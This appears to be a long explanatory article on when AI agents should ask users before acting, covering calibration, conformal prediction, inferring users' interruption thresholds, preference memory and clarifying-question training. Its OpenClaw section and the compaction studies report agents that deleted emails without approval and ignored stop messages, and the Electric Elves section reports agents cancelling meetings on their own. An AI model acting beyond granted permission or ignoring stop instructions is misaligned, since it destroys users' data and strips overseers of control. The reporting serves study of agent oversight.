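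The simplest remedy is to keep a record of the agent's estimates and correct them. If 10 of the 200 emails that the agent gave a 1% chance of error turned out wrong, the builder should read its "1%" as 5%. This takes a lot of data when errors are rare, since an agent with a 5% error rate has about a 5% chance of sending 60 emails without a mistake. Changing how the agent reviews its work can also help. In the study that included the Gemini model, telling agents to look for bugs tended to give the best-calibrated estimates, though the agents remained overconfident. *Can an Agent Learn to Predict Its Own Failure?* (2026) trains the agent's confidence at each step to predict whether the whole task will succeed.

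### Limiting errors without calibrated confidence

*Robots That Ask For Help* (Ren, Dixit and colleagues, 2023) presents KnowNo, a method that can limit a robot's error rate even if the language model's confidence is badly calibrated. Suppose someone tells a robot to put the bowl in the microwave, and a plastic bowl and a metal bowl are on the counter. The language model writes four possible next steps, the software adds "an option not listed here", and the model gives each of the five a probability. KnowNo keeps the options whose probability reaches a threshold. If only one option remains, the robot carries it out. Otherwise, it asks the person to choose.

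The threshold comes from *conformal prediction*, a statistical technique that uses past cases with known answers. Ren and colleagues collected 400 scenarios, labelled the correct option in each, and noted the probability the model gave it. For a success rate of 85%, the basic method sorts these 400 probabilities from highest to lowest and uses the 341st as the threshold. If a new scenario comes from the same source, its correct option is equally likely to fall at any of the 401 places in the ranking, so it has at least a 341/401 chance of reaching the threshold, just over 85%.

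This argument doesn't depend on the model's probabilities being accurate. A poor model produces a low threshold, so more options pass and the robot asks more often. In a kitchen experiment with an 85% target, KnowNo asked for help in 67% of cases with Google's PaLM-2L and 86% with the weaker GPT-3.5.

The 85% is an average over all possible sets of 400 scenarios, so Ren and colleagues adjust the threshold to make the guarantee hold for 99% of such sets. They also extend the method to tasks with several steps, scoring each past task by the lowest probability the model gave the correct option at any step. When a robot arm sorted food with a target of 75%, it completed 74% of the tasks, compared with 38% without help. It asked at 58% of the steps, whereas a simpler method with the same planning success asked at 72%. The arm still needed help at least once in 92% of the tasks.

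Researchers have since tried to reduce the number of questions. In *CoFineLLM*, Wang, Vorobeychik and Kantaros (2025) trained a small model to leave fewer options above the threshold. In a simple grid world with a 95% target, their robot needed help at 9.7% of steps, compared with 12.7% after ordinary training, and completed as many missions correctly. *Adaptive Stopping for Multi-Turn LLM Reasoning* (2026) extends the guarantee to language models that determine how many turns to take before answering.

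KnowNo's guarantee assumes that new scenarios resemble the old ones, that the person always answers correctly, that the text given to the model describes every relevant object, and that the robot can carry out the step it chooses. For an office agent, the first assumption would fail whenever the user took on a new kind of work, and the second whenever the user approved something without reading it.

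The guarantee also gives every mistake the same weight. Emails are 9% of the decisions in the working day, so an agent could get every email wrong and still meet an 85% target. A builder could calibrate the emails separately, with a stricter target. But for a 99% target, conformal prediction needs at least 99 emails with known answers before it can rule out any option, and a user who sends two a day would take ten weeks to supply them.

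## Inferring one person's threshold from both kinds of complaint

An agent should ask when q × L, the expected loss from acting, is greater than c, the burden a question places on this particular user. Once the agent has estimated q and L, it can use each complaint to estimate c. If the user objects to a question, they probably found the interruption worse than the risk of a mistake, so c is probably above q × L for that decision. If the user objects to an action, they would rather have been asked, so c is probably below q × L.

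Suppose the user objects to a question asked when the expected loss from acting without asking was 0.4 minutes, and to an action taken without asking when that loss was 3 minutes. The user's threshold, c, then probably lies between 0.4 and 3 minutes. If the agent instead counted the complaints as one vote for fewer questions and one for more, they would cancel out and it would learn nothing about c.

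### A worked example

Users sometimes complain about a sensible question or don't object to a needless one, so it is safer to treat these limits as probable than as certain. Suppose the agent starts with three equally likely values of c: 0.2, 1 and 5 minutes. Suppose also that the user complains with probability 0.6 when the agent made the wrong choice given that user's c, and with probability 0.1 when it made the right one.

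The agent first asks about a file name when the expected loss from acting without asking is 0.4 minutes, and the user complains. If c is 0.2, the question was worthwhile and the probability of a complaint was 0.1. If c is 1 or 5, the question was a mistake and the probability was 0.6. Using Bayes' rule, the agent multiplies the starting probability of each value of c by the probability of the complaint given that value, then rescales the results to add up to 1. Later the agent sends an email without showing it to the user, at an expected loss of 3 minutes, and the user complains again. Acting was wrong if c is 0.2 or 1 and right if c is 5, so the multipliers for this complaint are 0.6, 0.6 and 0.1.

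| | c = 0.2 | c = 1 | c = 5 | Average c |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before any complaint | 0.333 | 0.333 | 0.333 | 2.07 |
| After the complaint about the question | 0.077 | 0.462 | 0.462 | 2.78 |
| After the complaint about the action as well | 0.125 | 0.750 | 0.125 | 1.40 |

An agent that is unsure of c should compare q × L with the average in the last column, because that is the expected value of c given everything the agent knows. After both complaints, the asking threshold is 1.4 minutes, so the agent should name files itself and ask about emails.

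The example also depends on the agent's estimates of the stakes. If the agent had put the expected loss of the email at 0.3 minutes instead of 3, the second complaint would suggest a c below 0.3, while the first would still suggest one above 0.4. The multipliers would then cancel, leaving all three values of c equally likely again. A developer who sees many complaints and an estimate of c that never settles should check the estimates of q and L before concluding that the user is inconsistent. An error that applies equally to every decision does less harm, because an agent that doubles every expected loss will also learn a threshold twice as high and make the same choices.

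### When only one kind of complaint arrives

Someone who objects only to questions supplies only lower bounds on c. If both complaints in the example had been about file names, the probabilities of 0.2, 1 and 5 would be 0.014, 0.493 and 0.493. The agent would be nearly sure that c isn't 0.2, but it could never learn from further complaints about file names whether c is 1 or 5. The average would approach 3 minutes, and only because the builder left out larger values. With 60 minutes as a fourth possibility, the average would approach 22, and the agent would send every email without showing it to the user, because of an assumption the user had never confirmed.

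A cruder learner does worse. Suppose an agent starts with a threshold of 0.3 minutes and raises it by 25% whenever the user objects to a question. After two complaints, the threshold passes 0.4 minutes and the agent stops asking about file names, as it should. But the user also objects to one in ten of the useful questions about emails, which at two emails a day makes one complaint a week. Nine of these complaints push the threshold above 3 minutes, so after about nine weeks the agent stops asking about emails too, even though the user's c has stayed at 1 minute.

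In practice, the data often provide only lower bounds. If a product requests approval for every action, its users can object only to the requests. The same happens when the log records replies to questions but not complaints about the agent's actions, which may arrive days later through another channel.

An agent can get upper bounds from questions the user answers without complaint, but only if it knows how often this user complains. Suppose the agent asks about ten emails and the user objects once. With the example's probabilities, the objection makes c = 5 six times more likely relative to c = 1, but each of the nine quiet answers makes it 2.25 times less likely. Together, the ten replies favour c = 1 by about 250 to one. If the user is more patient and complains about only 15% of unwanted questions and 2% of the others, the same ten replies favour c = 5 by about two to one.

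### Bad outcomes, silence and hurried approvals

Complaints about actions tend to follow bad results, because of outcome bias and because a user may never notice an email that went well, so they are weaker evidence. If a user whose c is 5 would still object with probability 0.4 after an email caused trouble, the worked example ends with probabilities of 0.09, 0.55 and 0.36, and the threshold is 2.4 minutes instead of 1.4. Asking about emails is still the better choice, but by a much smaller margin.

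The effect on silence is far larger. With the example's original probabilities, silence after an unseen email has a probability of 0.9 if c is 5 and 0.4 if c is 1, so ten unseen emails without a complaint would favour c = 5 by more than 3,000 to 1. But suppose the user reacts only when an email goes wrong, which happens 5% of the time, and then complains with the usual probabilities. Silence now has a probability of 0.995 if c is 5 and 0.97 if c is 1, and ten emails without a complaint favour c = 5 by only 1.3 to 1. If the agent also knows that all ten went well, the silence is no evidence about c. A learner that ignores outcomes can therefore become almost certain that a user doesn't want to see emails, after a short run of emails that happened to go well.

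A user who approves drafts without reading them can make the agent underestimate its chance of error, q. Suppose 10 out of 200 drafts contain a mistake, and the user reads only 40% of the drafts before clicking "yes". The user catches four mistakes, so the agent estimates q at 2% instead of 5%, and its expected loss at 1.2 minutes instead of 3. Because 1.2 minutes is below the threshold of 1.4, the agent stops asking. Requests that this user barely reads are hardly worth making anyway, but the emails are still riskier than the agent believes, so it sees no reason to protect the user in another way, such as checking the figures itself.

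### A general model of such signals

The probabilities of 0.6 and 0.1 are the same for a trivial misjudgment and a serious one. *Reward-rational (implicit) choice* (Jeon, Milli and Dragan, 2020) offers a more general way to model what people reveal through their reactions. It treats each reaction as a choice from a set of options, some of which the person never saw listed. The builder has to specify these options and then translate each one into something the machine might have done, a step called *grounding*.

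Switching off a robot is their clearest case. The person could have switched it off or done nothing. Switching it off corresponds to the robot stopping where it was, and doing nothing corresponds to the robot finishing what it had begun. The robot can therefore conclude that the person preferred the first course to the second. Jeon and colleagues then assume that people usually choose the better option, but not always:

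P(choice) = e^(β × r(choice)) / the sum of e^(β × r(option)) over all the options

Here r is how good the corresponding behaviour is for the person, and β is how reliably the person picks the better option. With two options, this is the formula reward models use to compare a pair of responses.

For punishment, Jeon and colleagues cite experiments in which people rewarded and punished a machine according to how well it did *relative to what they expected*. They therefore ground a punishment in the behaviour the person had expected. A complaint about a question fits this well. Complaining stands for "you should have acted", which has a value of −q × L, and saying nothing stands for the question, which has a value of −c. The probability of a complaint is then

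P(complaint about a question) = 1 / (1 + e^(−β × (c − q × L)))

For a complaint about an action, c and q × L swap places. With β = 1, the two complaints in the worked example give probabilities of 0.38, 0.51 and 0.11. The middle value is still the most probable, but 0.2 has regained much of its probability, because for a user whose c is 0.2, asking at an expected loss of 0.4 is only 0.2 minutes better than acting, and people often misjudge such small differences. This version also has a flaw, because it predicts that a user who doesn't care either way will complain half the time. A builder can correct for this by subtracting the effort of complaining from the value of doing so.

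As β grows, the probabilities become hard limits on c, and the two complaints imply only that c lies between 0.4 and 3. Hard limits are easy to compute with, but one stray complaint can leave no value of c that satisfies them all.

Jeon and colleagues combine different signals by multiplying their probabilities, and give each type its own β. A refusal could have a higher β than a click on "allow" because it takes some thought. Multiplying assumes that the signals are independent once you know what the person wants. Three furious messages about the same email break that assumption, and an agent that counted them separately would overreact.

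The options a person passed over can also be informative. Jeon and colleagues point out that a robot would technically obey "Do not go into the water" by standing still, but someone who wanted it to stand still would have said so. Similarly, a user who types "stop asking me about file names" could have typed the shorter "stop asking me", so the narrower wording suggests that other questions are welcome. The kind of feedback matters too. A user who cuts off the agent's access to the mail account presumably thought that writing "show me first next time" wouldn't be enough.

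All of this depends on guessing the options correctly. Jeon and colleagues warn that a robot with a wrong model of the person can learn a worse description of what people want than a designer could have written by hand. Their paper mainly organises earlier methods and doesn't test complaints about questions. For a product with a few complaints per user, a builder could reasonably start with the two fixed probabilities and switch to the formula once they have enough data to estimate β.

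### The agent's choices decide what it can learn

An agent can receive complaints about its questions only when it asks, and complaints about acting without asking only when it acts, so its own policy determines which complaints it can learn from. Shao, Bian and colleagues (2026), in *Deep Personalization*, faced this problem with Coco, an agent that watches a user's screen and offers help without being asked. They reasoned that if Coco learned only from reactions to its offers, it could learn to make fewer and fewer of them, leaving it with less and less to learn from.

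To remedy this, Coco's model reviews the recorded activity for moments when it stayed silent and the user then got stuck, repeated the same operation or asked an AI for help. It treats each as a missed opportunity to help. Shao and colleagues admit that the user may not have wanted help at these moments, and they rely on the user's later reactions to correct the mistakes. An agent that handles correspondence could similarly look for emails that it sent without showing the user and that the user then followed with a correction.

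The method made Coco much more active, which suited some users better than others. In a test with four simulated users, it raised the average F1 score of the smallest of the three models, Qwen-3.5-9B, from 0.19 to 0.48. Most of that gain came from two users who wanted a lot of help, one of whom saw the score rise from 0.14 to 0.81. The score stayed at 0.39 for the user who wanted help only when stuck, and rose only from 0.18 to 0.21 for the most reserved user. The false-alarm rate rose more than fivefold, from 4.7% to 24.9%, though Shao and colleagues call the increase slight. False alarms lead users to complain about interruptions.

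Ten people also used Coco for a week at their own computers. Its F1 score, estimated from their reactions, rose from 0.20 to 0.52. The estimate counts a missed opportunity only if the user asked Coco for help while it was silent, so the score would also have risen if users gave up asking. The study had no comparison group without the learning.

Asking gives the agent a second kind of evidence if it records its best guess first. The user's answer then shows whether acting on that guess would have been a mistake, and the builder can use this to correct the agent's estimates of q. Without the recorded guess, the log shows only that the agent asked and the user answered. The agent should hide some of its guesses from the user, because a user who sees a suggested answer may accept it out of convenience.

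The recorded guesses cover only cases where the agent asked, and those are usually the ones it found hard. To learn about the rest, the agent could ask about one randomly chosen file name a day. For a user whose c is 1 minute, this is a net loss of 0.6 minutes a day, because the question takes a minute and prevents an expected loss of 0.4 minutes. Sending an email the user hasn't seen, as an experiment, would be much harder to justify. The agent can instead show the draft and ask whether the user would have minded not seeing it, though that makes the question longer.

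### Thresholds that users set themselves

An early design by Pattie Maes's group at MIT checked the agent's guesses without asking the user anything. *Learning Interface Agents* (Maes and Kozierok, 1993) describes two such agents, one that sorts email and one that schedules meetings, and *Agents that Reduce Work and Information Overload* (Maes, 1994) presents the same design to a wider audience. The agent watches the user work and stores each situation with the action the user took. When a new message arrives, it finds the most similar stored situations, for instance the closest five, and predicts the action they best support. Its confidence is higher when those situations closely match the new one and the user took the same action in them.

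The user sets two confidence thresholds for each kind of action. Above the "tell-me" threshold, the agent suggests the action. Above the higher "do-it" threshold, it acts without asking and adds the action to a report that the user can read at any time. Below both, it doesn't show its guess but still compares it with what the user does next. When a guess the agent was unsure of turns out to be right, a small cartoon face in the corner of the screen looks pleased. The agent can make this comparison only while users do the work themselves. Once it has taken over an action, evidence about whether it was right depends on somebody reading the report.

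Maes and Kozierok suggest that users might set a higher do-it threshold for actions that are harder to reverse. The rule q × L > c determines how much higher. If the agent is well calibrated, its confidence is 1 − q, so it should act when its confidence is above 1 − c/L. During the working day, when c is one minute, the threshold is 50% for file names and 98.3% for emails. If the user gets busier and c doubles, the thresholds should fall to zero and 96.7%. Few people would find those numbers by moving sliders, and they would have to move every slider whenever they became more or less busy. An agent that learns c from complaints has to adjust only one number.

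Maes and Kozierok did have a good idea for helping users choose the do-it threshold. They plotted an agent's right and wrong predictions against its confidence, so that the user could see where the wrong ones stopped and set the threshold above them. They tested seven scheduling agents on several months' worth of meeting problems. The agents became confident about most of their correct predictions and almost none of their incorrect ones. However, the users were simulated, and Maes and Kozierok expected real people's inconsistencies to slow the learning.

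After a bad suggestion, the scheduling agent also asked the user whether it had misjudged how important a person or a topic was, and adjusted only the ratings the user said were wrong. When a user objects to an email, a present-day agent could likewise ask whether the problem was the wording or the lack of a preview.

### Starting with someone new

A new user has made no complaints, so the agent must start from other people's. Six of the ten people in the Coco study received no helpful suggestion on the first day. Maes's group had already met the same problem. In a 1995 interview quoted by Elon University, Maes said, "We found agents were learning the same things independently". For example, they learned that mailing-list messages matter less than personal ones. The agents learned faster once they collaborated. In the 1994 design, an agent that wasn't confident enough to make a suggestion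 could consult other users' agents.

For thresholds, *pooling* means using the spread of c among existing users as the starting probabilities for a newcomer. Suppose c is about 0.2 minutes for 20% of a product's users, about 1 for 60% and about 5 for 20%. After the two complaints from the worked example, the probability that c = 1 is 0.90, compared with 0.75 when the agent started with equal probabilities. Pooling does little harm to an unusual user. If a newcomer whose c is 5 objects to a question about an email, the probability that c = 5 rises to 0.60, compared with 0.75 without pooling. A second objection raises it to 0.90.

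Pooling works better for some quantities than others. Undoing a purchase takes about as long for everyone, so the agent can estimate L mostly from other users' experience. The chance of misreading a request depends partly on how a person writes. The value of c depends on the person's day and temperament, so the agent should switch from the shared estimate to a personal one sooner for c than for the other quantities.

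If the builder estimates the spread of thresholds in the pool only from users who complain, the estimate will leave out patient people and those who have already quit. Pooling also requires users to share some data. Coco keeps its record of the screen on the user's own machine, which protects privacy but prevents agents from learning most of what they could from each other's users.

### The Electric Elves

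The best-documented early attempt to learn when an agent should ask failed at first but later worked. In 2000, researchers at the University of Southern California assigned a software agent, called Friday, to each of up to ten members of their own group. The agents rescheduled meetings when their users were running late, found speakers for the weekly research meeting and ordered lunch. *Towards Adjustable Autonomy for the Real World* (Scerri, Pynadath and Tambe, 2002) describes this system, the Electric Elves.

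At first each Friday agent learned two decision trees, which are branching series of tests that end in a choice. Whenever a decision came up, the agent recorded about a dozen facts about the situation and asked what the user wanted done. It used the answers to learn the first tree, for choosing an action. It also asked whether the user wanted it to make such decisions alone in future, and used those answers to learn the second tree, for when to ask. Early tests looked promising. But when the second tree led Friday to ask and the user didn't reply, Friday waited indefinitely while the other participants sat in the meeting room. The researchers added a five-minute limit, after which Friday acted by itself.

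Once the agents ran around the clock, they made four serious errors:

- One cancelled its user's meeting with the division director, after generalising too far from a few examples.
- Another cancelled the group's weekly research meeting because its user hadn't answered within five minutes.
- A third postponed one meeting almost 50 times, by five minutes each time.
- A fourth volunteered its user for a presentation the user didn't want to give, again after a time-out.

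The agents had learned when to act alone from what their users told them, but a yes or no about "such decisions" doesn't include how bad a mistake would be. The decision tree treated the director's meeting like meetings that nobody minded missing. Scerri and colleagues thought the trees might eventually have learned all the exceptions, but only from a very large number of examples. The five-minute limit made things worse because it gave Friday exactly the decisions it had learned not to make.

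The replacement plans a sequence of transfers of control before the agent asks anything. In Scerri and colleagues' notation, H(5)A means giving the human five minutes and then letting the agent decide. Another step, D, buys time by changing the arrangements, for example by postponing the meeting. The value of each sequence depends on how good each party's decision is likely to be, how soon the person is likely to reply, how much the delay harms everyone else and how much disruption postponing causes. The table shows some of these values, where higher is better.

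| Meeting, and where the user is | Act alone | Ask and wait | Ask, then act | Ask, postpone, then act |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small, in the office | 14.8 | −277 | 41.9 | 42.05 |
| Small, away from the department | 14.8 | −60 million | 31.4 | 28.0 |
| Large, in the office | 14.6 | −7 trillion | 30.74 | 30.65 |

The huge negative numbers come from assuming that the penalty for waiting grows exponentially, so they are useful only for ranking the choices. Asking and then waiting forever is always the worst choice, and the best one depends on where the user is. For a large meeting with the user away from the department, asking first and acting at once both scored 14.6, because a reply was unlikely to arrive in time.

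The new agents monitored nearly 700 meetings over seven months and never repeated any of the four errors. The agents usually decided at least half of the postponements themselves. Their remaining mistakes were mostly small, such as asking a few minutes too early. This is a before-and-after comparison within the developers' own group, so it can't show how much each change contributed. The designers also gave a fourth postponement of the same meeting an infinite penalty, which would have stopped the endless delays under almost any method.

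The new system mostly gave up learning personal thresholds, so its success is not evidence for that approach. The designers supplied the penalties, and users added their own limits through a form. Some forbade their agents to move meetings to lunchtime. A user who always answered when in the office could forbid the agent to act alone there. The decision trees' failure does show how much a learner gains from having the stakes built in, because the trees had to learn from a handful of answers that a director's meeting is different. A learner that already has an estimate of L needs the user's complaints only to find c.

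People also adapted to the agents. Some users began arriving a minute or two early so that Friday would not decide they were late and postpone the meeting. Their logs would contain fewer complaints about unwanted postponements, even though the agent's judgment had not improved.

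## Remembering preferences across contexts and over time

A language model keeps nothing from one session to the next, so the software around it has to save what the agent learns about a user's limits from complaints and add it to the model's input in later sessions. If a user answers a question about a file name with "just pick one" and the software saves "the user doesn't like questions", the agent may send the next email to a supplier without showing it to the user first.

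An agent should save each preference with its scope. It should record whose preference it is, because a colleague who shares the agent may want something else. It should record the context and the kind of action, because people want to approve some actions and not others. Each preference also needs a date, because a bad experience can change what the user wants, and without dates the old and new entries contradict each other.

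### The instruction that OpenClaw apparently lost

An agent can lose a preference within a single session. In February 2026 Summer Yue, director of alignment at Meta's superintelligence lab, asked an OpenClaw agent to suggest which emails in an inbox to archive or delete. Yue added "don't action until I tell you to", according to the posts that Willison (2026) reproduces. The agent started deleting anyway. It kept going after Yue sent three messages by phone telling it to stop, and Yue had to run to the computer to shut it down. By then it had deleted hundreds of emails, according to Windows Central's *Meta's safety director handed OpenClaw AI agents the keys to her emails*.

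Yue concluded that the instruction had disappeared because of *compaction*. A model can read only a limited amount of text at once, called its context window. *Context Compaction Theory* (2026) explains that when a session nears that limit, the agent replaces its record of the session with a shorter version, and whatever the shorter version omits no longer reaches the model. Ahmed (2026) reports in *The world’s largest tech gathering is talking about ‘accountability laundering’* that Yue had first tried the agent on a small "toy" inbox. That had worked for weeks, but the real inbox was big enough to trigger compaction.

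This is plausible but unproven. Yue had earlier deleted every "be proactive" line found in the agent's files, but admitted that one might have remained. Futurism's *Safety Last* reports that the agent answered "Yes, I remember" when Yue asked afterwards whether it remembered the instruction, but the question had just reminded it. A lost instruction also doesn't explain why the agent ignored new messages. According to Tom's Hardware's *AI tool OpenClaw wipes the inbox of Meta's AI Alignment director*, readers told Yue that OpenClaw has a built-in response to a plain "stop". All three of Yue's messages were worded differently, which may be why the agent ignored them.

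A controlled test shows that compaction can cause this kind of failure. *Lost in Context Compaction* (2026) describes 100 sessions in which an agent cleaned up an inbox and needed approval before deleting anything. The agent never deleted anything without approval before compaction, but it did in 30 sessions afterwards. In 28 of those 30, the summary had left out the instruction to get approval. When the user repeated the instruction right after compaction, the agent still broke it in 13 sessions out of 100.

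Summaries seem especially likely to lose the instructions that matter here, those about how to work and what to leave alone. *Benchmarks Are Surprisingly Compaction-Friendly* (2026) reports that in real coding sessions, compaction dropped these instructions six times more often than instructions about what to build. The agent then still has its task but no longer has the user's limits on how to do it. Compaction barely changed task scores in the paper's tests of models with long context windows, so a developer who monitors only task success could miss the problem.

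The usual remedy is to store rules outside the conversation. The review *Securing and Auditing Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) reports that summaries kept an average of only 17% of users' constraints in one set of tests, while extracting the constraints in a separate step preserved most of them. VelvetShark's *OpenClaw memory masterclass*, by one of OpenClaw's maintainers, also recommends putting lasting rules in files, but warns that "Prompts aren't enforcement".

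Yue's agent saved the rule "show the plan, get explicit approval, then execute" after the incident. Taken literally, the rule would require approval even for naming a file, and users would soon complain that an agent following it everywhere asks too often.

### Inferring a preference from a visible history

Agents can adapt to a user to some extent when the evidence is in front of them. Li, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *PrefIx*, defined 14 attributes of how an agent deals with a user, with 31 possible settings. The attribute for confirmation has three:

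- *Each*: the user wants to approve every action.
- *Batch*: the user wants to give one approval for a group of related actions.
- *Silent*: the user wants the agent to act without asking.

GPT-4.1 simulated the users. Each user had one setting and had to reveal it through behaviour without stating it. For example, a Silent user might become impatient when the agent stopped to confirm something. The agents asked for confirmation through a tool, so the researchers could compare the order of requests and actions with what the user's setting called for.

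Four models worked on 283 tasks, with and without a sample of the user's earlier conversations. With the sample, the average rating for how well the agent matched the user's preference rose 18.5%, from 3.28 to 3.88 out of 5. The gain ranged from 4% for Kimi K2 to 32% for Gemini 3 Flash. Ratings of the wider user experience rose by 7.6%.

Some of the improvement may not come from the history, because the two conditions also had different instructions. Only the agents that saw the history were told they would lose marks for unnecessary messages and confirmation requests, so they could have scored better just by asking less. The four models also served as the judges. Their individual ratings were unreliable, but their combined ratings of preference fit agreed fairly well with those of five volunteers on 20 conversations (a correlation of 0.75).

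### Four months with the same user

Each PrefIx user had one preference and one task. The same group's later benchmark, MemPABench, tests whether an agent can remember many preferences for months. Li, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Why Bother Me Again?*, adapted the 14 attributes to an assistant that handles both work and personal matters. One of them is the autonomy level:

| Setting | What the agent does alone | What needs approval |
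|---|---|---|
| Reactive | Looks things up and makes recommendations | Every draft, change to a record and outward action |
| Self-directed | Also writes drafts and makes routine changes to records | Important changes to records and every outward action |
| Autonomous | Everything, and reports afterwards | Nothing |

Each of the four simulated users has 28 settings, one for each attribute at work and one for each in personal life. The work and personal settings differ for about a third of the attributes. The agent spends 99 sessions with each user over a simulated four months, with 83 tools for email, calendars, shopping and so on. In 94 sessions, it works on live tasks and the user reacts to what it does. In one of these, it sends a text without checking, and the user replies that anything going to someone else "needs to be run past me first". The other five sessions follow a script in which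 the agent's behaviour causes a problem and the user changes one preference.

Li and colleagues then tested the agent in short new sessions, where it had to choose a setting explicitly and could use its memory but not the old conversations. They ran every combination of four models (GPT-5.6-Sol, Qwen3.8-27B, HY4-Preview and DeepSeek-V4-Flash) and four memory systems. The simplest system, file memory, condenses old conversations into a text file that the model reads in full. The other three search a store for entries that resemble the user's latest message. Simple retrieval keeps the raw messages, while Mem0 and MemOS create shorter memories from those messages.

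The table shows the percentage of correct choices, averaged over the models. The third column covers only attributes whose settings differ between work and personal life, and the agent must get both settings right. The fourth covers only preferences that changed, and the agent must choose correctly both before and after the change.

| Memory | Correct setting | Correct in both contexts | Correct before and after a change |
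|---|---|---|---|
| None | 49.6 | 21.8 | 11.2 |
| Simple retrieval | 49.9 | 20.8 | 15.0 |
| Mem0 | 50.0 | 22.2 | 14.2 |
| MemOS | 50.0 | 19.9 | 10.8 |
| File memory | 59.2 | 14.4 | 25.4 |
| Told the right setting | 99.0 | 99.5 | 98.3 |

Random choices would be right 45.2% of the time, so four months of feedback helped very little. Only file memory clearly improved on having no memory, by 9.6 percentage points (95% interval 3.9 to 15.6). Preferences about what the agent does, such as whether it asks before acting, were harder than preferences about how its replies read. Without memory, the agents chose correctly for 40.3% of the preferences about actions, below the 44.4% expected by chance. File memory raised this to 54.3%.

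### Why retrieval found events instead of objections

The retrieval systems had usually saved conversations about the right subject, but they rarely gave the model the user's reaction. Li and colleagues examined a sample of what the models saw before choosing and found an applicable preference in 7 of 334 cases with the three retrieval systems, compared with 60 of 111 with file memory.

These systems search for text similar to the user's latest message, which probably explains the difference. A request to email a supplier resembles earlier messages about suppliers, but it has few words in common with "run it past me first". In one case, a user had objected to an unprompted reminder from the agent, and all four memory systems had stored the objection. When a similar decision came up, simple retrieval returned the reminder without the objection, and the agent again chose to contact the user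 unprompted.

This failure comes from one way of searching, so retrieval could still work with another. A developer could search by the action the agent is about to take, and store preferences separately from the record of past tasks. File memory avoids the problem because the model reads the whole file every time, but this means the file has to stay short.

### How a rule spreads to the wrong context

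File memory's weakness was that preferences were recorded with the wrong scope. One user wanted the agent to handle several errands together, until it failed to book a cheap flight while handling three at once. The user then asked it to take one thing at a time in personal matters. In the file, this request appeared under a general heading, and a later correction from work appeared only as a narrow exception. When the user raised several topics at work and wanted them handled together, three of the four models took them one at a time in every repeat.

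With file memory, the agent got both contexts right in 14.4% of cases, compared with 21.8% without memory. The comparison used only 18 pairs of preferences, and the difference could be due to chance (95% interval for the change −17.1 to +1.4 points). There is stronger evidence that file memory led the agent to apply one context's preference to the other. It did so in 26.9% of cases, compared with 6.0% without memory, where any match was a coincidence.

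When an agent wrongly applies a preference from one context to another, a user who objects both to questions and to actions taken without asking can have either complaint. If the agent applies "show me every message first" from work to family, it will ask about messages to the user's sister. If it applies "just send it" from family to work, it will send a customer an email the user never saw.

### When the model knows the preference

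Models that were told the right setting nearly always selected it, but they didn't always follow it. For five of the settings, the agent's behaviour matched its correct choice only 60% of the time, compared with 95% for the others. Two of the five were asking for all missing details at once and asking for them one by one. The models tended to ask too little and make assumptions instead. In one session, HY4-Preview chose to ask for missing details one by one, then said that nothing was missing and picked the time of a calendar entry itself. The user replied, "You really should have asked me what time I wanted to arrive".

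The benchmark is probably weaker evidence of whether a model would wait for approval, because software held back any action that the agent's chosen autonomy level didn't allow. An ordinary agent without that software would have to hold itself back.

Real users may also be harder to learn from. Li and colleagues based the four users on characters from the television comedies *The Big Bang Theory* and the American version of *The Office*. A language model extracted the preferences from transcripts, and the researchers checked them and set 25 of the 112 themselves. They changed the names so that models couldn't recognise the characters, and this worked, since guesses based on the disguised profiles were barely better than chance. But another model played the users, and it was instructed to react clearly whenever the agent did something relevant to the preference being tested. Real users often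 say nothing, so an agent in ordinary use would have less evidence than these agents.

### A sample preference record

A record with explicit fields could prevent several of these errors, though MemPABench didn't test one. It should keep the user's words separate from the agent's interpretation, so that a later reader can see how far the agent has generalised. It should also record the source of each claim. *Securing and Auditing Long-Horizon LLM Agents* reports that condensing memories often preserved a claim but dropped the limits on its use. This happened in 48 of 49 combinations of memory system and model. Storing a label for the claim's authority eliminated the unauthorised actions that resulted.

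The software should look up these records by person, context and action just before the agent acts. A narrow record should override a general one, and a new record should replace an old one with the same scope. The same review describes tests in which memories that only accumulated entries performed worse than no memory once earlier facts had reversed, while withdrawing the contradicted entries kept answers accurate.

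For the user who was asked about a file name and later found that the agent had accepted a supplier's two-week delay, the records might look like this:

| Field | File names | Emails to suppliers |
|---|---|---|
| Person | This user only | This user only |
| Context | Work | Work, outside the company |
| Kind of action | Naming a new file | Sending an email that agrees to a date, price or other commitment |
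| Preference | Choose a name without asking | Show the draft and wait for approval |
| Not covered | Renaming or deleting existing files | Drafting, and one-line acknowledgements |
| Evidence | "Just pick one", in reply to a question about meeting notes | The user told the agent to stop doing things without asking, after it accepted the delay |
| Interpretation | Tentative, because the reply may have been about that file only | The limit to commitments is a guess, because the user's words were broader |
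| Date | 2 November 2026, morning | 2 November 2026, afternoon |
| Expiry | 2 February 2027, unless the user confirms it | None, but check with the user on 2 February 2027 |

The expiry rules differ because the mistakes have different consequences. If permission to name files lapses too early, the user gets one needless question, but if the requirement to show emails does, the agent may send another commitment the user hasn't seen. That requirement should therefore last until the user changes it, and the scheduled check lets the user drop it if it becomes a nuisance.

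## Training a model to ask at the right time

An agent can have a note that the user wants to see drafts and still send the email without asking, because training has made it more likely to act than to ask. Ordinary preference data can cause this, because raters compare single replies. Suppose a user asks how many national basketball championships Louisville has won, without specifying the men's or the women's team. One reply gives the men's total, and the other asks which team the user means. The first looks complete. The second would lead to a better answer for a user who meant the women's team, but the rater never sees that answer.

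Zhang, Knox and Choi (2024), in *Modeling Future Conversation Turns to Teach LLMs to Ask Clarifying Questions*, suspect that this is why language models so often guess, and propose a different way of collecting ratings.

### Judging a question by the conversation that follows

In one training method, each rater answers the model's question and reads its next reply before judging the question. Several people rate the same request because they may interpret it differently. If three of five raters take a request to be about the men's team and two take it to be about the women's, an answer giving the men's total satisfies only three of them. A clarifying question can satisfy all five, so it is preferred. If all five mean the men's team, the two responses tie, and ties go to the direct answer.

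Zhang and colleagues tested this with simulated raters. They took factual questions with one or more answers found by human annotators, and created one simulated user per answer. For each question they generated six clarifying questions and a direct answer, and ranked these responses by the share of users who ended up with the answer they expected. They then trained the model with direct preference optimisation, which makes the better response in each pair more likely relative to the worse one, without a separate reward model.

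The table shows how well the final answers matched what the users expected (F1, out of 100), for three small base models.

| How the model learned | Llama 2 | Llama 3 | Gemma |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always answers directly | 21.1 | 24.8 | 21.1 |
| Always asks, from examples only | 25.9 | 31.5 | 28.8 |
| Always asks, with ordinary ratings added | 28.3 | 30.9 | 29.5 |
| Always asks, with ratings of what follows added | 32.8 | 36.5 | 33.9 |
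| Chooses whether to ask, with ratings of what follows | 24.3 | 29.1 | 24.6 |

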